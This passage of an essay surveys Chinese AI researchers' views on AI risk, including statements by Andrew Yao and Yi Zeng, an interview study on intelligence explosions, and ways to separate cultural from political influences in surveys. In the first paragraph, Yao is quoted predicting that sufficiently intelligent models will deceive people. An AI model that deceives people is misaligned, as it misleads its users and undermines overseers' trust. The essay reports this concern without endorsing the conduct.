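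Andrew Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, was among the signatories. He also signed the 2024 statement from the next meeting, in Beijing, which warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In June 2025, according to MIRI, he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". A month later he told an interviewer that human-level AI was arriving faster than expected and lacked the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). That interview appears to be his latest detailed public statement on the subject.

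Yi Zeng has been even more outspoken. According to MIRI, in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training giant AI models, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. At the panel with Sanders in 2026, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. Sanders asked whether the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Zeng agreed the danger was real but gave no probability of his own.

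Zeng was also the panel's optimist. In Pekingnology's transcript, he disagrees with the Canada-based researcher David Krueger about how superintelligence might treat people, and suggests it could become "super altruistic" and live in a "symbiotic society" with humans and other species. He draws on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that knowledge and action belong together. Zeng combines a serious fear of extinction with hope for a very good future, much as the Asian-educated group did in 2023. His example shows that a person can coherently hold both views, but a single example cannot establish that Chinese philosophy is the cause.

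Other leading Chinese researchers emphasise different dangers. Logogram describes three of them:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He has consistently expected human-level AI around 2045 and has written hopefully about humanity merging with a "superbrain".
- Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. He previously worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade.
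- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has treated loss of control as a present problem caused by unreliable systems rather than a future one caused by superhuman intelligence.

Huang's date is close to the 2023 survey's worldwide HLMI forecast of 2047 and several years later than the Asian-educated group's estimate of about 2040.

These statements show the range of opinion in China, but not how common each opinion is. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they attribute explicit concern about existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, likewise traces China's AI safety institute to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

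### Interviews from March 2026

A small interview study gives a rather different impression of opinion in China. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. They asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster until the process no longer needs people.

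A professor from China said that when he raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, people did not believe it was possible. He also said Chinese AI companies were focused on applications and making money. Participants with German and British perspectives described similar scepticism, and one doctoral student contrasted it with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

This does not necessarily contradict the early HLMI forecasts of Asian-educated researchers, because someone can expect HLMI within 20 years through steady progress without believing in an intelligence explosion. The professor was also describing readers on social media, not conference authors. He seems to have taken the idea of an explosion seriously himself, since he expected companies to remove people from AI research and said that researchers would become irrelevant.

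The interviews cannot separate the effects of region and employer. Participants at leading AI companies said their colleagues discussed self-improving AI regularly and with their managers' encouragement, while academics described a culture of scepticism. One participant said an academic who raised such ideas risked being called a "crackpot". The professor and the doctoral student were both academics, so their remarks may reflect universities' distance from the leading companies as much as national culture.

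Field and colleagues call their international observations speculative. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 (14%), ten of whom they found through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, such as commercial priorities in China and professional caution in universities, which a future survey could ask about directly.

### Separating culture from politics

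Cultural and political explanations often predict the same answer. A researcher educated in China may be hopeful about AI because of her family's experience, her schooling, state media or trust in the government, and all of these were part of growing up there. Knowing only where she studied is not enough to tell which of them shaped her view.

In at least one survey, most of the Asian-educated group were emigrants. In 2019, 39% of respondents with a known place of study had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 12% of all respondents worked there, so at least about two thirds of the Asian-educated group must have worked elsewhere. The share may have been lower in 2023, when the survey covered more venues. State funding and limits on speech in their home countries would have had less influence on emigrants' current work, which makes both weaker explanations for the group as a whole.

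Some political attitudes survive emigration. In the 2019 survey, the 16 Chinese-educated respondents who rated their trust in the Chinese military gave an average of 1.01, compared with 0.27 among US-educated raters. Only people working in the United States or China rated it, and 60 of the 66 ratings came from the United States, so at least ten of the 16 worked there. Even if all six ratings from China came from Chinese-educated people, the published averages imply a rating of about 0.9 among the other ten. This is a tiny group, and trust in a home country's army may last longer than a belief about AI.

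If current politics explains the regional differences, emigrants' answers should move towards those of their new colleagues the longer they stay abroad. Researchers educated in Taiwan could also be compared with those educated in mainland China. The two groups share a language and much cultural heritage, but those in Taiwan grew up under a different government and with a freer press. Similar answers from the two groups would support a cultural explanation, while different answers would support one based on politics or economic history.

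People who emigrate may have had unusual views before they left, so the best design would question them twice. A team could survey final-year students in China who plan to study AI, and then survey the same people three years later, when some have moved abroad. The effect of moving is then roughly

(change among those who left) − (change among those who stayed)

Suppose the share of researchers giving extinction a probability of at least 10% falls from 50% to 45% among those who left and rises from 45% to 47% among those who stayed. The estimated effect of moving is the first change minus the second, or −7 percentage points. The two groups already differed by five points before anyone moved.
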